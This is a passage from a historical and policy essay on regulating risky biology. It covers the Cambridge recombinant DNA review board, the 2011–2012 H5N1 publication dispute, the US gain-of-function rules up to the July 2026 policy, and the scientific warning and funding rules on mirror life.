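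Another gap concerned money. A few weeks before the meeting, Berg was horrified to learn that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, had secretly sought a patent on a key technique. Cobb thinks that if this had become public in time, the scientists' attempt to regulate themselves would have looked like a way to get rich.

### The citizens' board in Cambridge

In 1976 Harvard University planned to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Some of its biologists objected, and the city council held two crowded hearings, the first on the day the NIH issued its guidelines. Time quoted Mayor Alfred Vellucci, a longtime opponent of Harvard, as warning that "something could crawl out of the laboratory, such as a Frankenstein". According to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, the council voted five to four in July for a three-month halt to P3 and P4 experiments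 and decided to set up a review board.

The city manager, Sullivan, had to choose the members of the review board. He rejected a panel of supporters and opponents because each side would spend its time trying to win over the neutral members (Sullivan, 1976). He also rejected a panel of scientists, because they disagreed about the hazards and he doubted he could find knowledgeable ones without preconceived views. He instead named nine residents, including a structural engineer, a nun, a former mayor, a public health nurse, an infectious disease doctor, and Krimsky.

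The board members met twice a week for four months and heard both sides like a jury, according to Cambridge Day. None of them had done biological research. They agreed unanimously that the work should proceed under conditions, and on 7 February 1977 the council adopted their recommendations by nine votes to none, with even Vellucci in favour.

The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) went further than the NIH guidelines. It required every P3 experiment to use at least an EK2 system and banned anything more hazardous. Institutions had to try to detect whether engineered bacteria had escaped into their workers, and to include a member of the community on their safety committees. Violators could be fined $200 a day and have their laboratories closed. The ordinance covered every recombinant DNA experiment in the city, regardless of who funded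 it, so it applied to private companies, which the NIH guidelines did not bind.

The board members asked for protections that the experts had not required, so they did more than learn the facts and stop worrying, which is how the deficit model could explain their decision. Cambridge Day gives that explanation some support, reporting that the scientists who favoured the research had the better data. Sullivan had asked the board only whether P3 research might harm public health, a remit as narrow as Asilomar's. One board in a university city cannot show how other citizens would decide, but its decision is evidence against the fear that lay people would forbid what they did not understand.

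The process in Cambridge caused a delay. The Economist's *One city's concern* put it at seven months, about as long as the scientists' own moratorium.

### Whether scientists were avoiding outside control

Critics say that the scientists at Asilomar regulated themselves to keep others from doing so, and there is good evidence for this. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg feared that the plasmid panel's recommendations would turn into legislation, and the scientists united after hearing the lawyers. Berg wrote that the participants had a stake in not leaving the rules to others.

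The wish to avoid outside regulation cannot explain how the controversy began. In 1973 no official was threatening to regulate gene splicing, and most of the public had never heard of it. The biologists at the Gordon Conference created the threat of outside control by publishing their worries. By 1975 the threat was real and seems to have made the scientists at Asilomar stricter, because their rules had to satisfy people who were not there. *Dealing With Experts*, by Science for the People, argues that research careers give some scientists a stake in exploiting discoveries quickly. The moratorium shows that such scientists can still agree to wait, at least briefly.

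Berg's main defence is that openness won the public's trust. The people who raised the alarm had the most reason to keep quiet, and journalists were free to describe their quarrels afterwards. Congress never passed a restrictive law, but Fredrickson describes about five years of "recriminations and anxiety", with lawsuits, angry town meetings and bills in Congress. In March 1977 a television interviewer asked Berg whether he regretted speaking out. According to Distillations, he answered that it had been right at the time, but that he did not know what he would say if he had to do it over again.

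In *Taking responsibility*, the historian of science J. Benjamin Hurlbut (2025) argues that self-regulation of this kind can secure public acquiescence for a while but has eventually produced "reactive distrust". His claim is hard to test because nobody can observe what would have happened if the public had taken part from the start. Berg noted that countries which ban genetically modified food accept drugs made with the same techniques. If Asilomar had caused a general distrust of gene splicing, one would expect people to distrust the drugs too.

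### The anniversary meeting of 2025

In February 2025 about 300 people from six continents met at Asilomar to discuss the future of biotechnology. The organisers tried to correct the omissions of 1975 by inviting social scientists, activists, Indigenous people and many young researchers, and by putting biological weapons on the programme. Cobb, who attended, found the younger participants most interested in fairness, access and the environment.

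The participants had too many subjects to agree on one statement. They drafted nearly 30 "entreaties", or earnest requests for consideration, and published the 27 that at least a tenth of the participants endorsed. One condemned biological weapons, and others dealt with AI and with mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. The authors who addressed reviving extinct animals could only set out the arguments on each side. Cobb contrasts this with 1975, when the scientists had one limited aim and could settle it by a vote. The organisers of the first meeting had excluded people and subjects that mattered, but this also made agreement much easier.

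In 2004, Berg doubted that the method would work for disputes about deeply held values, or where money was at stake. Imperiale, who helped lead the discussions of AI in 2025, finds it hard to imagine another meeting like the first because the tools are now so cheap and common. He also no longer thinks researchers alone should decide how science moves forward.

Cobb reports that, despite the wider guest list, participants did not discuss the genetic alteration of human embryos and said little about experiments that make viruses more dangerous, although the organisers had specifically raised them.

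## The bird flu papers and the rules that followed, 2011 to 2026

In December 2011 a US advisory board recommended that two journals leave key details out of two papers on bird flu. Each paper described an altered form of H5N1, a flu virus that seldom infected people but had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. The altered viruses could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch and pass on flu much as people do. Unlike the molecular biologists of 1974, who had put off certain experiments, the bird flu researchers had already finished theirs and were waiting to publish.

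### Dangerous papers before 2011

Editors and officials had been arguing about such papers for a decade. The Australian mousepox paper appeared in 2001. Later that year, anthrax sent through the mail killed five Americans, and politicians began to take an interest in what biologists published. In 2002, researchers in New York State reported that they had built poliovirus from its published genetic sequence.

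In February 2003 a group of journal editors and scientists published a joint statement in *Science*, *Nature* and other journals. They accepted that publishing a paper might occasionally do more harm than good, and said that an editor who thought so should have the paper changed or reject it. They gave no criteria for identifying such papers, and editors rarely identified any.

Later that year a committee of the National Research Council, chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink, argued for reviewing risky work before it began. It listed seven kinds of experiment to review: those that would make a vaccine ineffective, make a pathogen resistant to drugs, make it more harmful, help it spread, change the species it infects, help it escape detection, or make it usable as a weapon. The committee did not propose to ban any of them. The government took its advice and set up the National Science Advisory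 Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), made up largely of scientists from outside government.

In 2005 American researchers reconstructed the virus that caused the 1918 flu pandemic. The health secretary asked the new board for its opinion shortly before the work was due to appear, and the board supported publication. The same year, health officials asked the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* not to publish an analysis of how terrorists might poison the American milk supply. The journal waited a few weeks, listened to the officials' concerns and published the paper in full. The board had never advised withholding any part of a paper before it saw the bird flu papers.

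### The board changes its mind

Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam had sent his paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin had sent his to *Nature*. The NIH had funded both studies. According to MDedge, a medical news site, the board feared that someone could endanger public health by using a full account of how the researchers had made the viruses. It wanted the journals to print the general findings without the methods, and the government to find a way to give the missing details to people who needed them. The advice was not binding, and the editor of *Science* said the journal's response would depend on whether the government produced such a plan.

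On 20 January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day halt to experiments that might make H5N1 spread more easily between mammals. They wanted time to explain the benefits of the work and to let governments discuss it. Yandell reported in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that the halt lasted until January 2013, much longer than planned. Like the moratorium of 1974, it involved a small group of people who knew one another. But it applied only to new experiments and did not settle what would happen to the two papers.

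In February the World Health Organization (WHO) invited 22 people, mainly flu scientists and officials, to a meeting in Geneva. They concluded that nobody could quickly set up a system for sharing the details with selected readers, so they preferred publishing the papers in full after a delay to publishing only parts of them. They also asked the researchers to extend their halt. A group with more security specialists might have tried harder to find a way to share the details selectively.

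The US board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised versions of the papers. Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) describes the meeting as recalled by Michael Imperiale, a virologist who was then a member. Officials handed out the drafts in the room, because a foreign government considered one of them too risky to post or e-mail. Redaction was no longer practical, so the members had to choose between publishing the papers in full and not at all. Francis Collins, the director of the NIH, and Anthony Fauci, whose office had funded the research, argued for publication.

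The board voted unanimously in favour of publishing Kawaoka's paper. It voted 12 to 6 in favour of publishing Fouchier's, subject to further review and revision, according to the NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012). Its stated reason, quoted by KFF, a health policy organisation, was that nothing in the new versions seemed likely to "immediately enable misuse". Some of the new information was reassuring. CIDRAP, a news service at the University of Minnesota, reported in *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* that Kawaoka's virus had not killed any of the ferrets.

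Outsiders could not fully check the board's reasoning because its evidence included unpublished epidemiological data and security information, according to the NIH's announcement, reprinted in the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *NIH Statement* (2012). One board member, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, complained afterwards that officials had arranged the meeting to get the result they wanted. The agency that had paid for the research did argue its case at the meeting, but six members still voted against Fouchier's paper.

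Dutch officials also held that Fouchier needed a licence to send his manuscript to an American journal, because European export controls on sensitive technology applied to it. Fouchier replied that the controls exempted basic research. He at first threatened to submit the paper without a licence, but then applied under protest and received one in late April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, both in full. A Dutch court upheld the licence requirement in 2013, but an appeal court set that ruling aside in 2015 on procedural grounds, which left it uncertain whether a scientist in the Netherlands needs a licence to submit such a paper.

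### Would redaction have worked?

Supporters of redaction wanted readers to learn that H5N1 could become transmissible between mammals, but not how to make it so. Governments could act on the warning without knowing the methods. The warning was also an information hazard, but Fouchier had already announced his result at a conference in September 2011, so only the details could still be withheld.

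Those who favoured full publication replied that health officials needed the details, because laboratories that monitor birds might spot a dangerous strain early if they knew which mutations mattered. Imperiale found this argument compelling. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist then at Harvard, had doubts about it because of a drug-resistant flu virus that had spread around the world a few years earlier. He told Undark that virologists had already studied one of its mutations in the laboratory, where it crippled a common flu strain, but that the same mutation became an advantage as that strain evolved in nature. If a mutation's effect depends so heavily on the rest of the virus, findings from one laboratory strain may mislead people monitoring others.

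Lipsitch's point weakens the case for publication more than the case for redaction, because findings are useful for surveillance only if they apply to many strains, while someone who wanted to do harm would need them to apply to just one.

Redaction would have been hard to carry out, though. Colleagues and reviewers had already seen the papers, and a skilled virologist could probably have guessed much of what was missing. Most of the Swiss scientists interviewed the following winter also raised this second objection. Public health laboratories in dozens of countries had good reason to ask for the details, which would probably have leaked if shared with all of them.

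No one had a system for deciding who should receive the details. Since 1985, American policy had been to either classify federally funded basic research or leave it open. If a federal agency had kept the details, anyone could have requested them under freedom of information law, while export controls made it difficult to send them to foreign scientists. Countries that supplied samples of the virus had recently negotiated an agreement giving them a share in the benefits of research on it, and would have resented being refused the details.

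Managed access was possible in principle, since the NIH was already vetting researchers who wanted human genetic data. But the NIH had created that system in advance and asked scientists to deposit their data in it, whereas the board needed a system for papers that two editors were already waiting to publish.

The National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017) describes such a decision as one made under uncertainty, because people know which outcome they want to avoid but cannot give it a probability. This helps explain why reasonable people on the same board disagreed. No misuse of either paper has come to light since, but this is weak evidence that those who voted for publication judged the risk correctly, because even a serious risk may not lead to harm within 14 years.

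### From withholding papers to withholding money

Redaction could not prevent laboratory accidents. After 2012 scientists argued less about whether to publish such experiments than about whether anyone should do them.

On the first day of the board's March meeting, the US government issued a policy on dual-use research of concern that covered a list of pathogens and toxins. Agencies had to regularly review the research they funded. If a researcher's plan for reducing the risk was inadequate, the agency could request voluntary redaction or refuse or end the funding, according to Domestic Preparedness, a trade journal. Withholding funding was a stronger option than redaction, and agencies could use it much earlier.

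In 2014 Lipsitch and a co-author used records of laboratory infections to argue that each such study carried a small but real risk of starting a pandemic. They also described safer ways of getting the same information. Several virologists replied that the pair had misread the records and exaggerated the danger. Kawaoka said his work had already shown that countries should stockpile bird flu vaccine, and he doubted that the safer methods were good enough.

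Accidents at government laboratories then drew attention to the dispute. That June, dozens of employees of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) may have been exposed to anthrax. In July, officials found six forgotten vials of smallpox virus in a storage room at the NIH, and the public learned that the CDC had mistakenly shipped a dangerous flu virus. None of these accidents involved gain-of-function research, but they made it harder to argue that good laboratories do not make mistakes.

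The same month, about 20 people, most of them academics, met in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Some wanted to demand a moratorium, but others thought this too hostile to experiments. They settled on a statement calling for an assessment of risks and benefits, which hundreds of scientists signed. Hundreds also signed a rival statement expressing confidence in existing safety standards. One of its organisers, the virologist Vincent Racaniello, argued that "you cannot tell scientists what to work on" because nobody knows where the next good result will come from. Polanyi had said much the same about planning science.

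A few months later the Obama administration halted new federal funding for gain-of-function studies on influenza and certain coronaviruses while it assessed the risks. The halt also affected less risky work. Undark interviewed a virologist whose grant for a low-risk flu strain was on hold for months, and another who had to stop all laboratory work on seasonal flu. Both had an interest in complaining, but the government later judged some of the suspended projects to be low-risk, which supports their complaint that the halt was too broad.

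The government lifted the halt in 2017. From then on, an anonymous committee at the Department of Health and Human Services reviewed proposals for work that might create or enhance a pathogen likely to spread widely and cause severe disease. One team that wanted to study naturally occurring mutations in a weakened form of the Covid-19 virus applied to the NIH in February 2022. A panel judged the work worth funding but sent it for the committee's review. The team had no template for the documents it had to provide and did not submit them until January 2024. In July it learned that the committee had rejected the proposal, partly because so much time had passed that the results might no longer be useful. Undark asked Imperiale to look at the case. He could not tell without more information whether the work was dangerous, but he was sure that the review had taken too long.

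The Covid-19 pandemic greatly increased pressure for stricter rules. Scientists still disagree about whether it began with infected animals or a laboratory accident in Wuhan, where the NIH had funded some coronavirus research. The pandemic also exposed a weakness in the 2017 definition, because the virus did enormous damage while killing only a tiny fraction of the people it infected. Zimmer and Mueller (2023) reported in The New York Times that critics wanted oversight of a wider range of viruses for this reason. The advisory board proposed wider oversight in January 2023.

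In May 2024 the Biden administration issued a policy that required special review of more studies, though fewer than an earlier proposal would have covered (University of Nebraska Medical Center, *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies*, 2024). Many people on both sides could accept this compromise. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins who often warns against impeding virus research, told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that she was "cautiously optimistic". A critic of risky research complained that the government would not tell the public enough about the projects it reviewed.

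The NIH planned to apply the new policy from 6 May 2025, but on 5 May President Trump signed an executive order calling for it to be revised or replaced.

### The policy of July 2026

Trump's order required a new policy by 2 September 2025 and a halt to "dangerous gain-of-function research" until then. According to the University of Maine, the NIH announced in June 2025 that it would end support for such work in countries of concern or where oversight was inadequate, and suspend the rest. In a letter to the NIH on behalf of 40 organisations, the American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2025) objected to the suspension of dozens of grants, including some for research "long recognized as essential to public health". Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute, puts the number of suspended projects at 40. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and which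 doctors can treat.

The replacement came more than ten months late. The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, forbids federal funding for research that seeks or achieves any of seven outcomes, or has a substantial risk of doing so, if it "could result in significant negative societal consequences". Most of the outcomes resemble the Fink committee's categories:

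| Outcome in the 2026 policy | Closest category of the Fink committee |
|---|---|
| Making a biological agent more harmful, which includes creating mirror organisms | Making a pathogen more harmful |
| Disrupting useful immunity to the agent or the effect of a vaccine | Making a vaccine ineffective |
| Making the agent resistant to useful drugs or other interventions, or helping it evade detection | Making a pathogen resistant to drugs; helping it escape detection |
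| Making the agent more stable, more transmissible or easier to disseminate | Helping a pathogen spread; in part, making it usable as a weapon |
| Changing which hosts or tissues the agent infects | Changing the species a pathogen infects |
| Making people, animals or plants more susceptible to the agent | None |
| Creating or recreating an eradicated or extinct agent | None |

The Fink committee wanted experts to review such experiments, but the new policy denies federal money to the experiments altogether. It also drops the 2012 policy's list of pathogens and toxins and applies to any biological agent. The bird flu experiments would probably fall under at least one of the outcomes. The reconstruction of the 1918 virus, which the advisory board did not want to suppress, would fall under the last.

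Research that could lead to an outcome on the list counts as "dangerous" only if the harm to society could also be serious. Such harm could be an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals or a loss of farm exports, and it may come from an information hazard. According to a footnote, some research will help produce medical countermeasures, and this benefit should count against the possible harm. So the ban still depends on weighing risks against benefits, which scientists had been arguing about since 2014.

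An agency may fund a second category, "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, after an outside review. This category covers work that could do serious harm and that experts would expect to lead to one of the seven outcomes with "a non-trivial likelihood". Research is prohibited if the risk is "substantial" and reviewable if it is "non-trivial", but neither term is defined numerically.

Before applying for federal money, the researcher in charge must decide whether the project falls into either category and confirm the decision in writing. If it might, the researcher and a committee at the institution, with at least five expert members, carry out a preliminary analysis of risks and benefits. If an agency is considering funding the project, the researcher and committee must then prepare a full assessment and a plan to prevent prohibited research. Researchers must keep checking their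 work after it starts. Anyone who finds that it may have become prohibited research must stop at once and notify the funding agency within 24 hours.

Surveys of American life scientists give some reason to doubt that this first step will work well. Few respondents had been trained to think about misuse, and some whose work fell into an official category of concern did not regard it as dual-use. The policy partly addresses this by requiring institutions to train researchers every year. Reviewers may also audit up to a quarter of the statements in which researchers report no danger.

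A single review body is to serve all federal agencies. Its members will be officials and experts in fields that include microbiology, ethics and law enforcement. They must declare that they have no conflicts of interest and give their names, unlike the members of the anonymous committee set up in 2017. They should normally answer within 90 days and must publish a yearly report on their recommendations. The agencies that fund research will choose the body and make the final decision on each grant, so the body is not entirely independent of the government, though it is independent of the researchers.

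Researchers and institutions that break the rules can lose their current federal funding and become ineligible for new life-science funding for up to five years. A violation by a single researcher may count against the whole institution. Institutions must also accept that compliance affects whether the government pays them, which makes it easier to sue them under the law against false claims for federal money. The penalties may apply to someone who fails to recognise that an experiment has unexpectedly become dangerous, as well as to someone who lies. This gives scientists a reason to think ahead, but also to avoid any experiment that might come close to breaking the rules.

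Most in silico research is exempt. Researchers may build computer models and even use them to design new forms of biological agents, unless the work involves a country or institution of concern. The rules apply once they propose to make the agent. The White House will convene a group to monitor AI in biology, including in silico research, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). The exemption does not account for cases in which the design itself is the information hazard, even though the policy's definition of harm mentions information hazards. It would make sense if making an agent were always much harder than designing one.

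The rules for journals are only advice. Editors "could consider" reviewing papers on potentially dangerous research more strictly than usual, and publishers should consider setting up procedures for this. If a journal asks, authors have to describe the precautions they took and any limits on information that their funder required. A researcher's plan may also include warning a publisher before submitting a paper. The policy concentrates on stopping the research before it produces anything to withhold, and it still does not create a way to share sensitive details with selected readers, 15 years after the advisory board asked for one.

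### Objections to the policy

ASM (2026) supports oversight of pathogen research but considers the definitions too broad, the penalties high and the line between "dangerous" and "potential" ambiguous. The definition of a risk mitigation plan supports the last complaint. Such a plan is supposed to let potentially dangerous work go ahead with changes, but the definition also says it is not a plan for allowing potentially dangerous research, which a cautious university lawyer could reasonably read as a ban.

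In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Allen Segal, chief strategy officer of the American Society for Microbiology, said the United States should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on research that helps detect and treat illness. Better facilities would reduce the risk of accidents, but they would not stop someone from misusing a published result.

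Lipsitch had wanted stricter controls for more than a decade. He gave the 2025 order cautious support, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. But he told Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, that officials could apply the new policy in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive". An agency that read "substantial risk" as high probability and gave great weight to possible vaccines might approve nearly everything, while another might stop routine work on drug resistance.

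Gronvall went further and told Reardon that she thought the policy was meant to "put a chill on all kinds of research" on infectious diseases. She had been hopeful about the 2024 policy, so she does not object to every rule. The new policy's text gives little support to her claim about intent, since it permits work on medical countermeasures. ASPR's official summary, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), adds that the government does not mean to impede publication. Her prediction of a chill is more plausible. After the 2014 halt, for instance, the virologist Seema Lakdawala cut back her work with dangerous pathogens. Even so, in 2017 university safety officers had the police confiscate weakened flu viruses from her laboratory, and the university later acknowledged that the viruses were not dangerous.

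People who fear a pandemic from a laboratory are dissatisfied for a different reason, which is that the ban covers only federally funded research. Universities that receive federal money must also report dangerous research funded by others, but companies without federal funding are only encouraged to adopt similar checks. According to a footnote, stopping all such research in the United States would require a new law.

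### What is in force now

Different parts of the policy give different deadlines. The introduction gives agencies 180 days to issue guidance on how to apply it, while a later section gives them 120. The NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice to researchers, uses the shorter period and allows 90 days for setting up the review body. Galen Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, counts from the policy's release on 28 July instead of its date of issue, which moves each deadline back by eight days:

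| Step | Deadline counted from 20 July | Deadline counted from 28 July |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies set up the review body (90 days) | 18 October 2026 | 26 October 2026 |
| Agencies issue guidance (120 days) | 17 November 2026 | 25 November 2026 |
| Institutions set up their committees (180 days) | 16 January 2027 | 24 January 2027 |

CIDRAP took the 120-day deadline as the starting date and reported that implementation would come in mid-November. But the suspension ordered in 2025 has no fixed end date and continues until the agencies have issued their guidance and the review body exists. In late November 2026, Harvard Medical School was still telling researchers, in its *Immediate* list of regulatory changes, to watch for agency guidance, and said that the projects the NIH had flagged were paused.

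The 2026 policy has replaced the 2024 policy, but the review it provides for was not yet available to researchers in late November. Flagged projects remained under a suspension that began in 2025, including any that the new reviewers might allow. In August 2026 the NIH also published draft laboratory safety rules that would cover biological hazards more generally. They would replace its guidelines on recombinant DNA, which go back to the rules it issued after Asilomar.

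## Mirror life, 2024 to 2026

In December 2024, a group of 38 scientists published a warning asking colleagues not to create mirror life. Some of the group had until recently hoped to create it themselves. Nobody had yet done so, and the group thought it was at least ten years away.

Many of the molecules in living things are chiral, meaning they can exist in two forms that mirror each other like a left and a right glove. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed units. A mirror organism would have all of these reversed. Chemists already make individual mirror proteins and pieces of mirror DNA, but these are not alive and cannot multiply the way a mirror bacterium could.

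### How the enthusiasts changed their minds

In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to propose exciting projects for the US National Science Foundation to fund, and identified mirror bacteria as a strong candidate. They hoped to learn about the origin of life and to use the bacteria as factories for new drugs. John Glass, who builds synthetic cells at the J. Craig Venter Institute, recalled that everybody there thought the idea was cool and that no immunologist was in the room (Ornes, 2026, *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*).

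Chemists at Purdue University pointed out in 1992 that normal life would have no way to attack an escaped mirror organism, but the technology then seemed too remote for anyone to worry. Some people even expected mirror life to be unusually safe. According to *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life*, the geneticist George Church and the writer Ed Regis suggested in their book *Regenesis* that it would not interact with other life, so researchers could experiment on it in isolation. Church later signed the 2024 warning, which draws the opposite conclusion from much the same property, because organisms that cannot interact with a microbe may also be unable to fight it.

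The immune system recognises bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules, and most of its receptors fit only one handedness. Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, was not worried when he first heard about mirror life, because mammals can make antibodies against any shape. Then he considered that before the body makes most antibodies, immune cells must use chiral proteins to detect an invader and take hold of it. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, the article that carried the warning, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) add that the body struggles to cut mirror proteins into the fragments that help to start an antibody response.

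Ordinary bacteria regularly get through the gut and the skin, and a healthy body clears them. If it could not clear mirror bacteria, they might multiply until they killed their host, even without the toxins that make other bacteria dangerous. Animals and plants could be vulnerable in the same way, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect mirror ones. Adamala and colleagues could not rule out a microbe that spread through many ecosystems and fatally infected a large share of plant and animal species, including humans.

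The group behind the article grew out of the concerns of Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a foundation that had been compiling files on catastrophic biological risks, began funding him to study such risks, including mirror life. In February 2022 Esvelt described his fears to David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, hoping to learn what he had overlooked. Relman found nothing, and neither did the ecologists and immunologists he consulted. By early 2024 a larger group was asking experts to refute the hypothesis that mirror cells would threaten human existence. It included Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist who had shared a National Science Foundation grant to explore the technology. Glass told Ornes that the longer he discussed mirror life, the more he "started feeling ill" about where 20 years of his own work might lead.

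Several of the scientists who were convinced had good reason to look for a mistake, because the conclusion ruled out a project they had wanted to pursue. This counts against the possible objection that a foundation looking for catastrophes was likely to find one. The foundation, Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), also helps pay for the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which members of the group set up to continue the work.

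### Why they published, and what they asked for

The group gave two reasons for openness in the 299-page technical report that accompanied the article. The first was that the people most likely to create mirror life were well-meaning scientists, who could not avoid a danger they had never heard of. Szilard, by contrast, had wanted silence about fission because he feared what German physicists would do with the results. The second reason was that controls on misuse would need wide discussion, and there was still time for it. Making a mirror bacterium within a decade would take an effort on the scale of the Human Genome Project, so a malicious group could hardly do it alone. Before publishing, members of the group briefed the White House, the United Nations and the British and Singaporean governments, and they reached the Chinese government indirectly.

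Nobody had a recipe for a mirror bacterium, so the group could not have published one. The article describes possible technical developments only in outline and does not explain how anyone might use a mirror bacterium as a weapon. Even so, the warning is an information hazard, because people who want to do harm could learn from it that such an organism might be worth having. The group acknowledged that drawing attention to a threat is not always the best way to reduce it. The basic idea had been in print since 1992, which limits how much the warning revealed, but nobody had previously analysed it in such depth.

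The group's judgement depends on the work staying difficult until controls are in place. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisory board warned that progress could make mirror life cheaper and simpler to create, and so increase "the range of actors who might attempt" it. Ireland (2026) quotes the passage in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*.

Adamala and colleagues wanted no research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, and they wanted funders to say publicly that they would not pay for it. They also wanted to prevent anyone from producing a complete set of mirror genes or mirror proteins. They proposed no new restrictions on other research into mirror molecules, and thought that much of the work on ordinary synthetic cells should continue.

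The signatories said they would reconsider if compelling evidence showed that mirror life was not extraordinarily dangerous. This reverses the usual burden of proof in science by putting it on anyone who wants to do the research. Signatories writing in The Scientist (*Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*) called themselves "passionate defenders" of scientific freedom and described mirror bacteria as an exception.

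### From a request to a funding rule

In February 2025, nearly 100 people at the Asilomar anniversary meeting signed an entreaty against creating mirror life "unless future research convincingly demonstrates that it would not pose severe risks", according to Think Global Health. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for ‘mirror life’ bio-hazards* lists further meetings that year, including one chaired by the British government's chief scientific adviser and conferences in Paris and Manchester. Germany's biological safety commission endorsed the group's recommendations in September 2025, and UNESCO has recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells.

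The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and other philanthropies said they would not fund research leading to a mirror microbe. Britain's public research funder, UKRI, has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research with a "potential misuse risk", as The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports.

In July 2026, the U.S. government included mirror organisms in its ban on federal funding for dangerous research. Seven years earlier, a U.S. agency had funded early steps towards making them.

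The Carnegie Endowment's international *Mirror Life Policy Working Group* is working on wider rules and plans to recommend where governments should set limits. Its four chairs include the president of the European Research Council and Chenli Liu, who heads a research institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and signed the 2024 warning. *A Policymaker’s Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein and colleagues, November 2026) still described mirror life as something scientists might be able to create in 10 to 30 years.

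### How great the danger is

Some scientists think the group exaggerated. The American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) reports that the chemist David Perrin found the article more alarming than the technical report behind it. He thought the article said too little about how the immune system might respond and about the many drugs that might work against mirror bacteria. Glass told Scientific American (*Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*) that none of the authors could think of a countermeasure that would save the biosphere. Perrin and Glass may both be right, because a drug that cures patients would not protect forests or wild animals.

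Some evidence suggests that immune systems would have some defense against mirror microbes. Imperiale and Casadevall (2026), in *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, note that some bacteria already have coats containing right-handed amino acids, and that a vaccine based on one such coat produced antibodies. But they think that relying on such a response for survival would be "likely not ideal".

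Other doubts concern whether mirror bacteria would survive outside the body. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, expects them to compete badly with ordinary bacteria and saw little point in raising the alarm so early. At a Japanese symposium, the evolutionary biologist Chikara Furusawa argued that mirror bacteria could not acquire genes from natural ones, and so would adapt slowly if they escaped and were short of nutrients. He thought the global threat might be relatively low. His estimate applies to a weak microbe, but Adamala and colleagues also worried that people would later make a stronger one.

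These disagreements are hard to settle by experiment. Officials and experts at the British meeting noted that many of the risks would remain unclear unless mirror life was created, but the group wants to prevent that. Adamala and colleagues suggest testing how immune systems react to mirror molecules instead, and some of their critics want such tests too. The results might still be misleading because, as Zhu (2025) points out, a whole mirror bacterium would contain sugars whose handedness varies more in nature, and might therefore provoke a stronger response than mirror proteins or DNA do on their own.

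### Where to draw the line

Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, is the best-known opponent of early restrictions. He agrees that nobody should create a mirror organism that could endanger health or the environment, but he does not want fear of such organisms to stop work on mirror molecules. Companies and universities are developing dozens of mirror drugs, which the body breaks down slowly and reacts to only mildly. Zhu acknowledges that the same properties could make a mirror organism harmful.

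The practical dispute is about how far scientists may go before they reach an organism:

| Where to stop or review the work | Who suggests it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Before making a mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins | Kate Adamala | She thinks the remaining steps to a mirror organism would be fairly straightforward |
| Before making a complete set of mirror genes or proteins | Adamala and colleagues | Anyone who wanted a mirror cell would still face several hard and expensive steps |
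| When someone first builds an ordinary cell from its parts | Zhu | Governments would still have time to make rules before a mirror version was possible |
| Before making a fragile mirror cell more robust | Daisuke Kiga, a synthetic biologist at Waseda University | He expects the first mirror cells to be extremely fragile |

The mirror ribosome is the hardest case because it has a use of its own. Zhu's laboratory has been trying to make a simplified one since 2016 and is still years from success. He expects it to greatly speed up the search for drugs, since making mirror proteins by chemistry is slow. His group took nearly four years to make one piece of about 470 amino acids. Adamala and colleagues are right that there are other ways to make mirror molecules, but giving up the ribosome would still be a real loss. At a National Academies workshop, one suggestion was that the mirror ribosome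 might be a red line, and another was that it was too early to choose ways to reduce the risk.

Zhu compares a ban now to forbidding alternating current long before cities had electricity. The comparison is weak, because a microbe, unlike a power station, might be impossible to shut down. His proposal for a checkpoint is better, because it would let scientists learn more before governments wrote rules. But it is safe only if mirror components are still far from ready when someone builds the first ordinary cell, and laboratories like his are working on those components. According to *How to Safely Study “Mirror Life”* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2025), John H. Evans and four colleagues have proposed reviewing exploratory research at several decision points instead of banning it. Having several checkpoints would make safety depend less on predicting which technology will arrive first.

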